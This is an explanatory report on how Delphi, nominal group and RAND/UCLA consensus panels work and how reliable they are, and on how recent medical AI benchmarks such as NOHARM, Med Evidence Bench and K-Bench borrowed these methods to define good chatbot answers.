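Even with a good evidence summary, a panel's meeting can go badly, because only one person can speak at a time and the most senior or talkative member may get their way. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998), which drew on 177 papers about how groups decide, describes other dangers. People sometimes go along with a majority even when judging which of two lines is longer, and a group that wants to agree may settle on an answer before it has considered the alternatives. Formal consensus methods try to prevent these problems by fixing rules in advance about who answers which questions, who sees whose answers, and how the answers are combined into a result.

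### Three procedures

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which developed it around 1950 to forecast the effects of new technology on warfare. The experts never meet. In the classical version:

1. The organiser asks each expert which issues matter and turns the replies into a questionnaire. Many later studies skip this step and start with a ready-made list.
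2. The experts answer the questionnaire in private, usually on a numerical scale.
3. The organiser sends everyone the group's median and spread, without names. Experts whose answers fall in the top or bottom quarter may have to explain them, also anonymously.
4. The experts answer again and can keep or change their first answers.
5. The organiser repeats the last two steps and then takes the median of the final answers, or reports what share of the experts agree with each statement.

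Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, list three points at which organisers stop: when answers no longer change, when the experts reach consensus, or after a set number of rounds. The choice affects the result, because an organiser who continues until the experts agree will probably get agreement.

In the nominal group technique, experts meet in the same room but begin by writing down ideas alone and in silence. A facilitator collects one idea from each person in turn until the list is complete, then leads a discussion of every idea. Participants then rank or rate the ideas privately, and the facilitator combines the results. The silent start keeps the first idea from dominating the discussion and makes it harder for people to leave the thinking to others.

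Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in the 1980s to find out how many operations surgeons were performing for poor reasons. Trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so a panel has to extrapolate from the patients that trials do cover. According to *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001), staff review the research and write a list of about 200 to over 3,000 very specific scenarios. One scenario describes a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two particular coronary arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk.

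Each panellist rates the operation for each scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 means that the two are about equal or that the panellist can't judge. Panellists have to ignore cost and imagine an average patient with an average doctor. They first rate the scenarios alone at home, then meet for a day or two. At the meeting, each receives a sheet showing the spread of the panel's ratings and where their own lie. They discuss the scenarios on which they differ, then individually rate everything again. The moderator doesn't push them to agree. The meeting is meant to separate real disagreement about treatment from disagreement caused by tiredness or by misunderstanding the scenario.

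| | Delphi | Nominal group | RAND/UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | an open question or a questionnaire | an open question | an evidence review and a list of scenarios |
| What experts do in private | answer every round | write ideas, then vote | rate twice |
| What they learn of others' views | an anonymous summary, sometimes with reasons | ideas and arguments, face to face | an anonymous summary, then arguments face to face |
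| When they discuss | never | after listing the ideas | between the two ratings |
| Result | median, or share who agree | combined ranks or ratings | median, plus a test for disagreement |

Researchers use the names of these methods loosely. RAND's staff called the RAND/UCLA method a "modified Delphi", while Murphy and colleagues classify it as a modified nominal group. So a paper that reports a "modified Delphi" may describe a panel that met for two days or one that never met.

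### Nine ratings in two rounds

In an invented example, nine panellists rate a yearly PSA test for a man of 52 whose father had prostate cancer. At the meeting, they discover that the general practitioners had assumed the father was diagnosed in old age, while the urologists had assumed he was diagnosed in his fifties. This uncertainty is reducible, so under this method the panel splits the scenario in two and rates each version.

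| Panellist | First round | Second round, father diagnosed at 58 | Second round, father diagnosed at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GP | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| GP | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Epidemiologist | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| General internist | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Oncologist | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Oncologist | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Urologist | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Urologist | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The median of nine ratings is the fifth when they are in order. The test counts as appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees, however, the test counts as uncertain whatever the median. A panel of nine is usually said to disagree when at least three people rate the test 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The panel agrees when no more than two people rate outside the third of the scale (1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9) that contains the median.

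| | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 4–6 | Ratings of 7–9 | Median | Disagreement | Agreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | yes | no | uncertain |
| Father diagnosed at 58 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | no | no | appropriate |
| Father diagnosed at 80 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | no | no | uncertain |

For someone whose father was diagnosed at 58, the panel's ratings count as neither agreement nor disagreement, because three panellists rated outside the top third of the scale but only one of them in the bottom third. The verdict is still "appropriate" because it depends only on the median and the absence of disagreement.

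A verdict of "uncertain" covers two quite different situations, and anyone who sees only the verdict can't tell which one applies. In the first round, the panel was split, with hardly anyone in the middle. For the father diagnosed at 80, most panellists thought the benefits and harms were closely balanced.

A rating of "appropriate" means only that a procedure's benefits exceed its harms by enough to make it worth doing, not that a doctor must offer it. To decide whether a doctor must, the panel rates how necessary the procedure is in a third round, again from 1 to 9. A procedure counts as necessary if its median rating is at least 7, without disagreement. Panellists should give high ratings only if it would be improper not to offer the procedure and the patient has a reasonable chance of a benefit that isn't small. A model trained to recommend everything that a panel rated appropriate would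 recommend some procedures more strongly than the panel intended.

### Where to draw the line

A Delphi organiser might count every rating from 7 to 9 as a vote for the test. With the father diagnosed at 58, six of the nine panellists (66.7%) are in favour. The panel would recommend the test if the threshold for consensus is 66%, but would not reach consensus if it is 75%. If the epidemiologist gave a 7 instead of a 6, support would rise to 78% and pass both thresholds.

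That one vote wouldn't change the RAND/UCLA classification, but two votes could. If two of the three people who gave a 7 had given a 6, the median would drop to 6 and the test would be classified as uncertain. The result also depends on how disagreement is defined. RAND once tried a relaxed definition, which counts one rating of 1–3 and one of 7–9 as disagreement. Under that rule, one GP's rating of 3 would make the test uncertain. A strict definition required at least one 1 and one 9, and would have found no disagreement even in the first round.

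Fitch and colleagues give an example in which the usual definition clearly fails. Of 12 panellists, six rated a procedure between 1 and 3, four gave it a 6, and two rated it higher. The panel was split down the middle, but a panel of 12 needs four ratings in each outer third to count as disagreeing, and there were only two at the top. Researchers in Madrid devised a test that copes better with such cases:

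1. Find the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. Here they are 2.3 and 6.0, so the distance between them is 3.7.
2. Find the point midway between them, 4.15, and its distance from the centre of the scale: 5 − 4.15 = 0.85.
3. Calculate the limit: 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.85 = 3.63.
4. If the distance in step 1 is greater than the limit, the panel disagrees. Here it is, though only just.

In the first trials, the old and new tests gave different answers for 96 of 5,566 scenarios, or 1.7%. The researchers had picked the numbers 2.35 and 1.5 because they best reproduced the old results, so a close match was to be expected and is little evidence that the choice of test hardly matters.

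Thresholds matter more when many items lie near them. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study in which 77 spine surgeons decided what research on keyhole operations for disc disease should report. Of these, 58 completed all three rounds. Items with at least 75% support counted as strong agreement. Items with 50% to 75% went back to the panel and then needed at least 66% to count as moderate agreement. Of the 166 items with published results, 82 reached strong agreement and another 16 reached moderate agreement, so the lower threshold raised the share of accepted items from 49% to 59%.

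Critics rightly call consensus thresholds arbitrary, since there is no correct one. Organisers can still choose a threshold before they see any answers, and publish the spread of the ratings so that readers can apply another, but many don't. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which most Delphi studies reported whether they had reached consensus, but most had no formal criterion for it. Setting a very high threshold also has a drawback, because Murphy and colleagues warn that the stricter the definition of agreement, the blander the results. For example, almost any panel would agree that a doctor should discuss the benefits and harms of a PSA test. That statement would pass at 95%, but it wouldn't help a man decide whether to have the test.

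### Would another panel reach the same verdict?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the same RAND/UCLA exercise three times for both coronary revascularization (surgery or a balloon procedure to restore blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy. For each procedure, they randomly drew three mixed panels of nine from a list of experts nominated by specialist societies. All the panels judged which uses were inappropriate, and the revascularization panels also judged which were necessary.

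| | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary, inappropriate or not | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary, necessary or not | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy, inappropriate or not | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The kappas in the first and last rows are almost the same, although the percentages are far apart. The published figures imply that the coronary panels called only about one scenario in 20 inappropriate, so they would have agreed on most scenarios by chance. The hysterectomy panels called more than a third inappropriate.

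Fitch and colleagues conclude from this study that panels are more reliable when the evidence is strong, as it was for coronary procedures. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. After correction for chance, the coronary and hysterectomy panels were equally reliable at identifying inappropriate use. The coronary panels were much more reliable only when judging necessity, which the study didn't test for hysterectomy.

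A kappa of 0.52 leaves room for differences that matter. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the number of procedures classified as inappropriate could be twice as high with one panel's ratings as with another's. For necessary procedures, the variation was only 20%. They call the method "far from perfect" and advise against using the ratings alone to direct the care of individual patients. This advice matters to developers because a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person. All the panels used the same method, so the study can't show whether the meetings helped. Nine doctors who posted their ratings without meeting might have been just as consistent.

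The panels in that experiment had a similar mix of specialties. Panels with a different mix give different results, which is the method's best-documented weakness. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 studies that compared members of the same group and 30 that compared groups. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors do. People whose work is measured against performance criteria tend to be more critical of those criteria than other people are. The review found little general evidence about which characteristics matter beyond specialty, and no clear pattern between countries.

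If two urologists who rate the test 8 for the father diagnosed at 58 replaced the two most sceptical GPs on the invented PSA panel, support would rise from six of the nine votes to eight. Without any new evidence, the test would then easily pass a 75% threshold and the panel would meet the definition of agreement.

The usual response is to include several specialties, which Hutchings and Raine recommend because a mixed group can take account of more opinions. That makes the panel fairer, but somebody still has to decide how many urologists it should have. Fixing the mix before recruiting anyone and publishing the ratings by specialty both help. Murphy and colleagues judge that the choice of individuals within a specialty probably makes little difference if the group is large enough, though they base this on experience rather than clear research evidence.

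### Is the verdict more likely to be right?

A panel's judgements can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong, so accuracy must be tested separately. Delphi is easiest to test on questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, collected studies that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi was more accurate than the average judgement of people who never interacted in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with one tie.

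If Delphi were no better than averaging, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to two would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. For the five-to-one result against ordinary meetings, the figure is about 22%, so that evidence is much weaker than the ratio suggests. The counts also don't show how large the wins were, and Rowe and Wright describe Delphi as only "somewhat more accurate" than averaging. Other structured methods may do as well as Delphi. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review, found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats them. Of the six studies Rowe and Wright list that directly compare Delphi with nominal groups, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference.

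Most of the participants were students, and many of the questions came from almanacs, such as the diameter of Jupiter. People who know nothing about Jupiter have little reason to defend their first guess, so they move towards the average of the other guesses. Experts may behave differently. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on others. A Delphi panel of doctors should therefore stick to what its members know, which is difficult when a chatbot user's question spans several specialties.

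Medical panels' ratings can seldom be checked against a known right answer, but later trials made this possible for surgery on the carotid artery in the neck to prevent strokes. When a RAND/UCLA panel rated that operation in 1984, only one randomised trial existed. Six more appeared over the next 14 years. Fitch and colleagues report that the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed, and refuted none. This is the most encouraging result for the method, since the panel gave its ratings before the evidence came in. However, the trials didn't settle the scenarios behind the other 70% of operations, and two of the three researchers who made the comparison had helped to develop the method.

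Another study followed patients who needed coronary revascularization by an American panel's criteria. Those who had the procedure reported less angina and, after statistical adjustment, were less likely to die. But doctors may have avoided operating on patients who were frailer in ways the adjustment missed, so this is weaker evidence than the trials.

Panels don't always follow the research they have. In an experiment in England, 16 groups used a nominal group procedure to rate four treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants, for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. The participants were 135 GPs and 42 mental health professionals (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005, *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*). The groups differed in whether they were mixed or consisted only of GPs, whether they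 received a literature review, and whether they assumed realistic or ideal resources for health care.

The groups' ratings agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when a group had the literature review, which supports GRADE's requirement for one. It was also more likely when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed, and when the group consisted only of GPs. The assumption about resources made no difference. The finding about GPs complicates the advice to mix specialties, because a mixed panel may gain a wider range of opinion but follow the evidence less closely. A panel may have good reason to depart from the research, since trial patients may differ from a GP's patients. But it should explain why it did so, because a median rating doesn't show the reason.

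Murphy and colleagues note that consensus development is a way to make policy with the available information and can't create new knowledge. It therefore won't correct a blind spot that all the participants share, and neither will a majority vote.

### Persuasion or conformity

Opinions nearly always move closer together between rounds, but Murphy and colleagues found it unclear whether this convergence makes the group's decision more accurate. *Delphi Critique*, an attack on the method, calls the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". An expert who learns that eight colleagues gave a higher number knows that they are outnumbered but has no new information about the patient.

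Rowe and Wright tested how feedback affects forecasts in 1996. Some participants made their forecasts again without feedback, some first saw the group's mean and median, and some read other people's reasons but saw no averages. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to make them more accurate, which wasn't true of the other two groups. Some other studies have found that showing people only averages does no good, or does harm. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend that every panellist give reasons, including those whose answers are in the middle. They also advise against using extra rounds to force agreement when experts have settled on different views for good reasons.

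The RAND/UCLA meeting lets panellists hear many reasons, but also exposes them to each other's status and eloquence. Fitch and colleagues say that a good moderator can largely control this. They advise moderators not to ask an outlier to justify a rating in front of everyone, but to ask a neutral question, such as how one ought to approach this kind of patient. Panellists also give their second ratings individually, so nobody has to concede a point aloud.

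Even so, the numbers don't show why someone changed a rating. In the PSA example, one GP went from 3 to 7 for the patient whose father was diagnosed at 58, perhaps after realising that an early diagnosis in the father raises the son's risk. The meeting is meant to prompt changes like this. Another GP went from 3 to 5, perhaps for the same reason or perhaps to avoid delaying the group. To find out, an organiser has to ask for a written reason with every changed rating and keep the first-round ratings for comparison.

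### Language models on the panel

Panels are slow, so researchers have begun to try language models as panellists. In an earlier Delphi study, 24 experts answered 180 questions about the role of AI in pathology by 2030, on scales from 1 to 7. In 2024, Pantanowitz and colleagues put the same questions, slightly reworded, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are all now well out of date. They asked each model every question five times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. For both people and models, consensus meant that the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point.

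| | Questions with consensus |
|---|---|
| 24 human experts | 78.3% |
| GPT-3.5, five answers | 83.3–85.6% |
| GPT-4o, five answers | 93.3–99.4% |
| Llama 3, five answers | 89.4–100% |

The models beat the experts at every temperature, but each "panel" was one model answering five times. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so its five answers will be almost identical whether they are right or wrong. Their agreement shows only that the model is consistent. The models also never saw anyone else's answers and had no second round, so they skipped the steps that distinguish Delphi from a survey.

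Llama 3 at temperature 0 reached consensus on all 180 questions, including the 39 on which the experts did not. This is a fault if the experts were divided because nobody can know how pathology will look in 2030. The model's ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46.1% of the questions. At higher temperatures, the models' ratings differed significantly on fewer questions, which Pantanowitz and colleagues take as a sign of more realistic answers. The drop may be partly statistical, because a test on only five scattered ratings is unlikely to find a significant difference. No model's median rating matched the experts' on more than 46.7% of the questions.

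Matching the experts' answers wouldn't prove the models accurate either, since those answers are forecasts that nobody can check until 2030. The original study was also freely available online, so the models may have trained on it. Pantanowitz and colleagues caution that greater consistency among a model's answers isn't evidence of greater validity.

İyigün and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in January 2026. Each model rated how strongly it agreed that research on keyhole disc surgery should report each of the 166 items that the spine surgeons had considered. The models ranked the items in roughly the surgeons' order, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.71, but between 81% and 96% of their answers were in the top two of five categories of agreement. All three models endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons had supported, such as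 the use of forceps and graspers (30% support). Only one item had strong support from the surgeons but not from every model.

The models' answers matched the surgeons' published level of consensus, out of three possible levels, for 51% to 52% of the items. A program that always answered "strongly agree" would have scored 49%. The models were far more consistent with themselves than with the surgeons. When the researchers put 40 of the items to each model three times, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.87 and 0.94. Part of the bias came from the answer format, since two of the models became noticeably stricter when they had to reply with a single digit.

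Forecasting is a fairer test of models because their answers can eventually be checked against events. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DeLLMphi, in which several models, each primed with examples from a different skilled forecaster, revise their forecasts after feedback from a mediating model. The system closed about a quarter of the gap between ordinary forecasters and the best human ones. This gain in accuracy was measured on questions with numerical answers, and no comparable result exists for questions about what a doctor ought to do.

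Nello and colleagues gave AI the smaller job of rewriting statements that a human panel had rejected. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% agreed with it. People revised the failed statements for one panel. For the other, an AI system read the panellists' comments, searched a library of documents and drafted revisions with citations, which two researchers then checked.

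| | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Net gain as a share of failed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| AI-assisted revision | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The AI-assisted panel had the larger rise in the number of passes, but only because more of its statements initially failed. As a share of the failures, the two kinds of revision did equally well. No panel rated the failed statements again without revision, so some of the gain may come from a second vote alone. The first column shows perhaps the more interesting result, which is that two randomly chosen panels of 25 gave different verdicts on at least seven of 28 identical statements before any revision.

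A revised statement can pass because it is clearer and better supported, or because it no longer says anything people object to. The pass rate doesn't show which, and the researchers didn't measure whether the statements became more accurate. They conclude that AI substantially reduces the manual workload, but they didn't record the reviewers' time or the cost. Most of the researchers work for Helaglobe, an Italian company.

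## What happened when AI researchers used panel methods to define good answers?

Language models are unconvincing as panellists, but a human panel can still decide what a model should answer. Since late 2025, several research groups have borrowed parts of the guideline and consensus methods for this purpose. One used the nine-point scale of the RAND/UCLA method, and another copied how guideline panels divide their work and tie each statement to evidence. Most left out the step in which experts see each other's ratings, argue, and rate again.

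### NOHARM and its 4,249 options

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, made the most direct use of the RAND/UCLA scale. NOHARM is a test of medical advice based on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the records alone. The researchers released it in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They built it in three steps:

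1. Three physicians looked through a database of 4,356 consultations, picked 149 with enough detail, and changed anything that could identify a patient. Specialists then reviewed each case and its recommendations. In 61% of cases they supplied missing facts or adjusted the advice. A case could go in only if every specialist who reviewed it approved. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.
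2. Eight language models listed what a doctor might do for each patient, including things a doctor shouldn't do. A physician used AI to help merge near-duplicates, which cut 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 options, and physicians checked that each option was plausible.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. In all, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings.

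The ratings run from 1 to 9, but they also grade harm, using definitions from the World Health Organization:

| Rating | Should the doctor do it? | Possible harm from getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | severe, if the doctor leaves it out |
| 8 | yes | moderate, if the doctor leaves it out |
| 7 | yes | mild, if the doctor leaves it out |
| 4–6 | uncertain | none assigned |
| 3 | no | mild, if the doctor does it |
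| 2 | no | moderate, if the doctor does it |
| 1 | no | severe, if the doctor does it |

A RAND/UCLA panel rates whether a procedure is worth doing and whether a doctor must offer it in separate rounds. In NOHARM, a treatment has to meet both standards to get a 9. A good cream for mild eczema would earn a 9 on the original RAND/UCLA scale because its benefits far outweigh its harms, but it gets a 7 in NOHARM because nobody comes to serious harm without it.

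The scoring rule gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. An option counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise drops to moderate. One of the test's cases concerns a woman of 68 with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue. Suppose the physicians had given these ratings, which are invented:

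| Option | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose | 9 | 24 |
| Refer her urgently to an allergist | 8 | 8 |
| Explain which symptoms need emergency care | 7 | 1 |
| Give the next dose slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction | 2 | 8 |

A model replies that she should see an allergist, explains the warning symptoms, and suggests giving the next dose slowly. The reply's recall, the weighted share of the appropriate options it covers, is (8 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1) = 0.27. Its precision, the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, is (8 + 1) / (8 + 1 + 8) = 0.53. The final score, F1, is 2 × 0.27 × 0.53 / (0.27 + 0.53) = 0.36. Another reply that recommends holding the dose and referring her, but omits the warning symptoms, scores 0.98.

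The weights largely determine the result, but the physicians didn't set them. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose one from a range in which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a reasonable way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A panel could have made that kind of value judgement.

### What 95.5% concordance means

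Wu and colleagues report that the physicians reached 95.5% concordance on the options they rated appropriate or inappropriate. Concordance means that an option's three ratings lay no more than two points apart. The figure excludes options rated uncertain (4 to 6), where disagreements tend to end up. If three physicians rate an option 2, 5 and 8, for example, the middle rating is 5, so the option is uncertain under the usual RAND/UCLA rule and their disagreement wouldn't lower the 95.5% figure.

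For the remaining options the test is easy to pass, because three physicians who all think a doctor should do something must rate it 7, 8 or 9, and those ratings are at most two points apart. The 95.5% therefore shows that the physicians nearly always chose the same end of the scale, but they could still differ a good deal about harm. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though one physician expects mild harm from an omission (a weight of 1) and another expects severe harm (a weight of 24). A stricter measure is more informative. For 84% of the options, at least two ratings were identical and the third was at most one point away.

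The original method has about nine people rate, meet and rate again. NOHARM had three physicians rate each option once, without meeting. The usual test for disagreement can't work with three raters because it needs three ratings at each end of the scale. Each rater also has far more influence. A single physician who considers an omission moderately harmful can overrule two who consider it severe.

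The lack of a meeting may matter less than it seems, because specialists had already fixed the cases. Fixing the scenario beforehand would also have prevented the invented PSA panel's confusion over the father's age at diagnosis. But a meeting also lets a dermatologist learn about a trial that a colleague has read and they haven't. The evidence that RAND/UCLA panels are fairly reproducible comes from panels of nine that met, so it doesn't apply to three people who didn't. The list of options also doesn't come from a research review, so it could easily lack a sensible action that none of the eight models suggested. No reply would then lose points for omitting that action.

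The main results cover 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions.

That last result depends partly on what the researchers count as an omission. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the grading model often marked an action as missing when the reply only implied it. This strict grading also affected human doctors' scores. In a randomised part of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with AI. AI help raised their scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. The instructions asked for a complete answer, but a doctor may still not write down what seems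 obvious.

### Borrowing from guideline practice

NOHARM records what specialists think but not what they base it on. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, from November 2026, presents a test that also records the supporting evidence. Fourteen clinicians in four separate roles produced the test, Med Evidence Bench, which has 1,536 items in Chinese and 6,411 scoring criteria. Every criterion that contains a medical claim is linked to an evidence record, which identifies the exact passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook.

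An AI system checks each criterion against a library of about 40,000 documents and labels it verified, insufficiently supported, or not applicable to the case. Physicians review every finding and resubmit the criterion until it passes. For a guideline to count as support, the patient's age and condition, the laboratory method, the units and the region must all match those the guideline was written for. Each record has a version number so that the team can find the criteria that depend on a guideline if it changes, although they haven't yet tried this with a real revision.

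The wording of each criterion matches the certainty of its source. Annotators had to distinguish between findings that are "suggestive of" a disease, "highly suspicious for" it and "diagnostic of" it, much as GRADE reviewers match their wording to the certainty rating. Presenting conditional evidence as a definite diagnosis counts as a safety-critical error, and any safety-critical error reduces the score for the whole item to zero. This improves on rubrics that only check whether a reply mentions something, because a confident reply and a suitably cautious one can mention the same facts.

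The rules on conflicts of interest cover ties to the models under test, related products and organisations that write guidelines. Ties to guideline organisations are easy to overlook, but a physician who helped write a guideline may be slow to admit that it doesn't fit a particular patient.

Med Evidence Bench still falls short of a guideline panel in several ways. Its contributors are all clinicians, with no patients, and two reviewers settle disputes that a panel would put to a vote. The team relies on finished guidelines instead of reviewing the trials itself. It sorts sources into three tiers by document type and states that this isn't a validated grading system. A current national guideline goes in the top tier even if one of its recommendations rests on weak trials, though the record stores the guideline's own certainty rating separately.

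Three senior physicians who hadn't written any criteria then judged whether one model's replies met 1,296 of them. Their agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.81 when each physician was compared with the other two. It was lowest, between 0.48 and 0.69, for criteria about whether a piece of evidence applies to the patient and what follows from it. So physicians can still disagree about whether a reply meets an agreed criterion. These figures don't show how far the seven specialists who wrote the criteria would have agreed on what to include.

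The ten models answered at least 97% of the guideline questions correctly, but none earned more than 45% of the points for interpreting real laboratory reports. Some of this gap arose because the panel's criteria for matching evidence to a case required the reply to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the models were prompted only to interpret the report. They earned 16.5% of those points on average. A panel can reasonably want chatbots to cite sources, but a reader who sees only the total score would mistake a missing citation for poor medical judgment.

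### Four lighter borrowings

Other projects took less from panel methods. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 141 physicians in China wrote and checked 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots ask patients the right questions. AI drafted more than 60,000 criteria for it, and experts voted on them. A mixed panel wrote the rubric for *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which covers conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Only the smallest of these projects, *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* (Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues, 2026), ran a Delphi process, which it used to approve 15 questions and their reference answers.

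| Project | Borrowed | Dropped | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues | a shared bank of 73 general criteria; review of every case by a second physician | private ratings and a formal vote | macro-F1 of 0.71 to 0.84 between two groups of physicians |
| MedDialogRubrics, Gong and colleagues | guidelines as a basis; three independent votes with written comments; a two-thirds threshold | discussion; a second vote | none given for the experts; F1 of 75–79% between AI judges and experts |
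| K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues | a panel with patients on it; repeated revision until members agreed | private votes; publication of the full rubric | 89.4% identical verdicts between pairs of clinicians |
| Preventive medicine test, Alshahrani and colleagues | three rounds with anonymous feedback | a panel independent of the authors | unanimous by definition; high agreement between the two scorers |

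Only the preventive medicine figure measures agreement on what a good answer is. In ClinConsensus, K-Bench and the VERA-MH study, clinicians applied criteria that other people had already settled. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria that a reply meets and one for criteria that it doesn't. ClinConsensus's physicians judged about half of the criteria to be met, so the average macro-F1 of 0.77 corresponds to roughly 77% agreement and a kappa of about 0.54. Many of the disputed replies were sound in general but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital.

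ClinConsensus also tested its criteria on physicians, who wrote answers to 285 of the cases for a separate group of physicians to grade. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or about 34%. The models met between 40% and 52% of theirs, under a stricter grader. Zheng and colleagues gave credit only to answers that met at least 10 criteria, scoring them as (criteria met − 9) / 21. Since the median physician met nine, at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero.

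This doesn't necessarily mean that the doctors answered badly. The researchers had dropped cases on which AI replies met more than half of the criteria, so the remaining cases were hard or had demanding rubrics. Doctors may also write less than a long rubric requires, as they may have done on HealthBench Professional. A developer who rewarded a model for meeting all 30 criteria would teach it to write much longer answers than doctors do.

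Writing such criteria took 8 to 16 hours per case, and a second physician's review took another 2 to 4, for an estimated total of 35,000 to 40,000 hours across all cases. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at around 1.6 million yuan. That works out to a little over 40 yuan an hour, which seems low for hospital physicians, so at least one of the two estimates may be far off.

MedDialogRubrics saves most of that time by starting from AI drafts. Three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion, and the majority decides. This removes bad criteria efficiently but is a poor way to find missing ones, because experts can vote only on what the models drafted. The experts' comments can fill some gaps. But the team then merges overlapping criteria and rewrites them to reflect the comments without another vote, so no expert may have approved the final wording. In a Delphi study, the new wording would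 go back to the panel.

K-Bench's panel most resembles a guideline panel. Its ten members included clinicians, people with experience of therapy or of AI support, researchers and two AI developers. They met about every two weeks and kept an item only once they agreed that it was clinically meaningful and that raters could judge it from a transcript. Having patients help decide what a good conversation looks like is rare in this field and worth copying. However, the members chose the items through open discussion, without the private ratings that a formal method uses.

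Six clinicians then used the rubric on 151 transcripts. The most common rating became the official answer, and two researchers decided the ties. Overall agreement was 89.4%, but it varied widely. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 65.7% of the time on how severe a patient's suicide risk was, though most of their disagreements were between neighbouring levels such as high and imminent. They agreed 98.2% of the time on whether the chatbot had shown sound clinical judgement, but chance could explain much of that agreement. The models in the final comparison averaged 99.8 out of 100 on those items, and two clinicians who each pass 99% of replies at random will agree 98% of the time.

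Vowels and colleagues also found that an AI judge matched the official answers on 94.2% of items, and concluded that it applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because its 94.2% measures agreement with a consensus, from which voting has removed many random errors, while the 89.4% measures agreement between two individuals who both make such errors. If items have two possible answers and each clinician matches the consensus with probability *a*, two clinicians agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². This equals 89.4% when *a* is about 94.4%, so by this rough estimate the AI judge matched the consensus about as often as a single clinician would.

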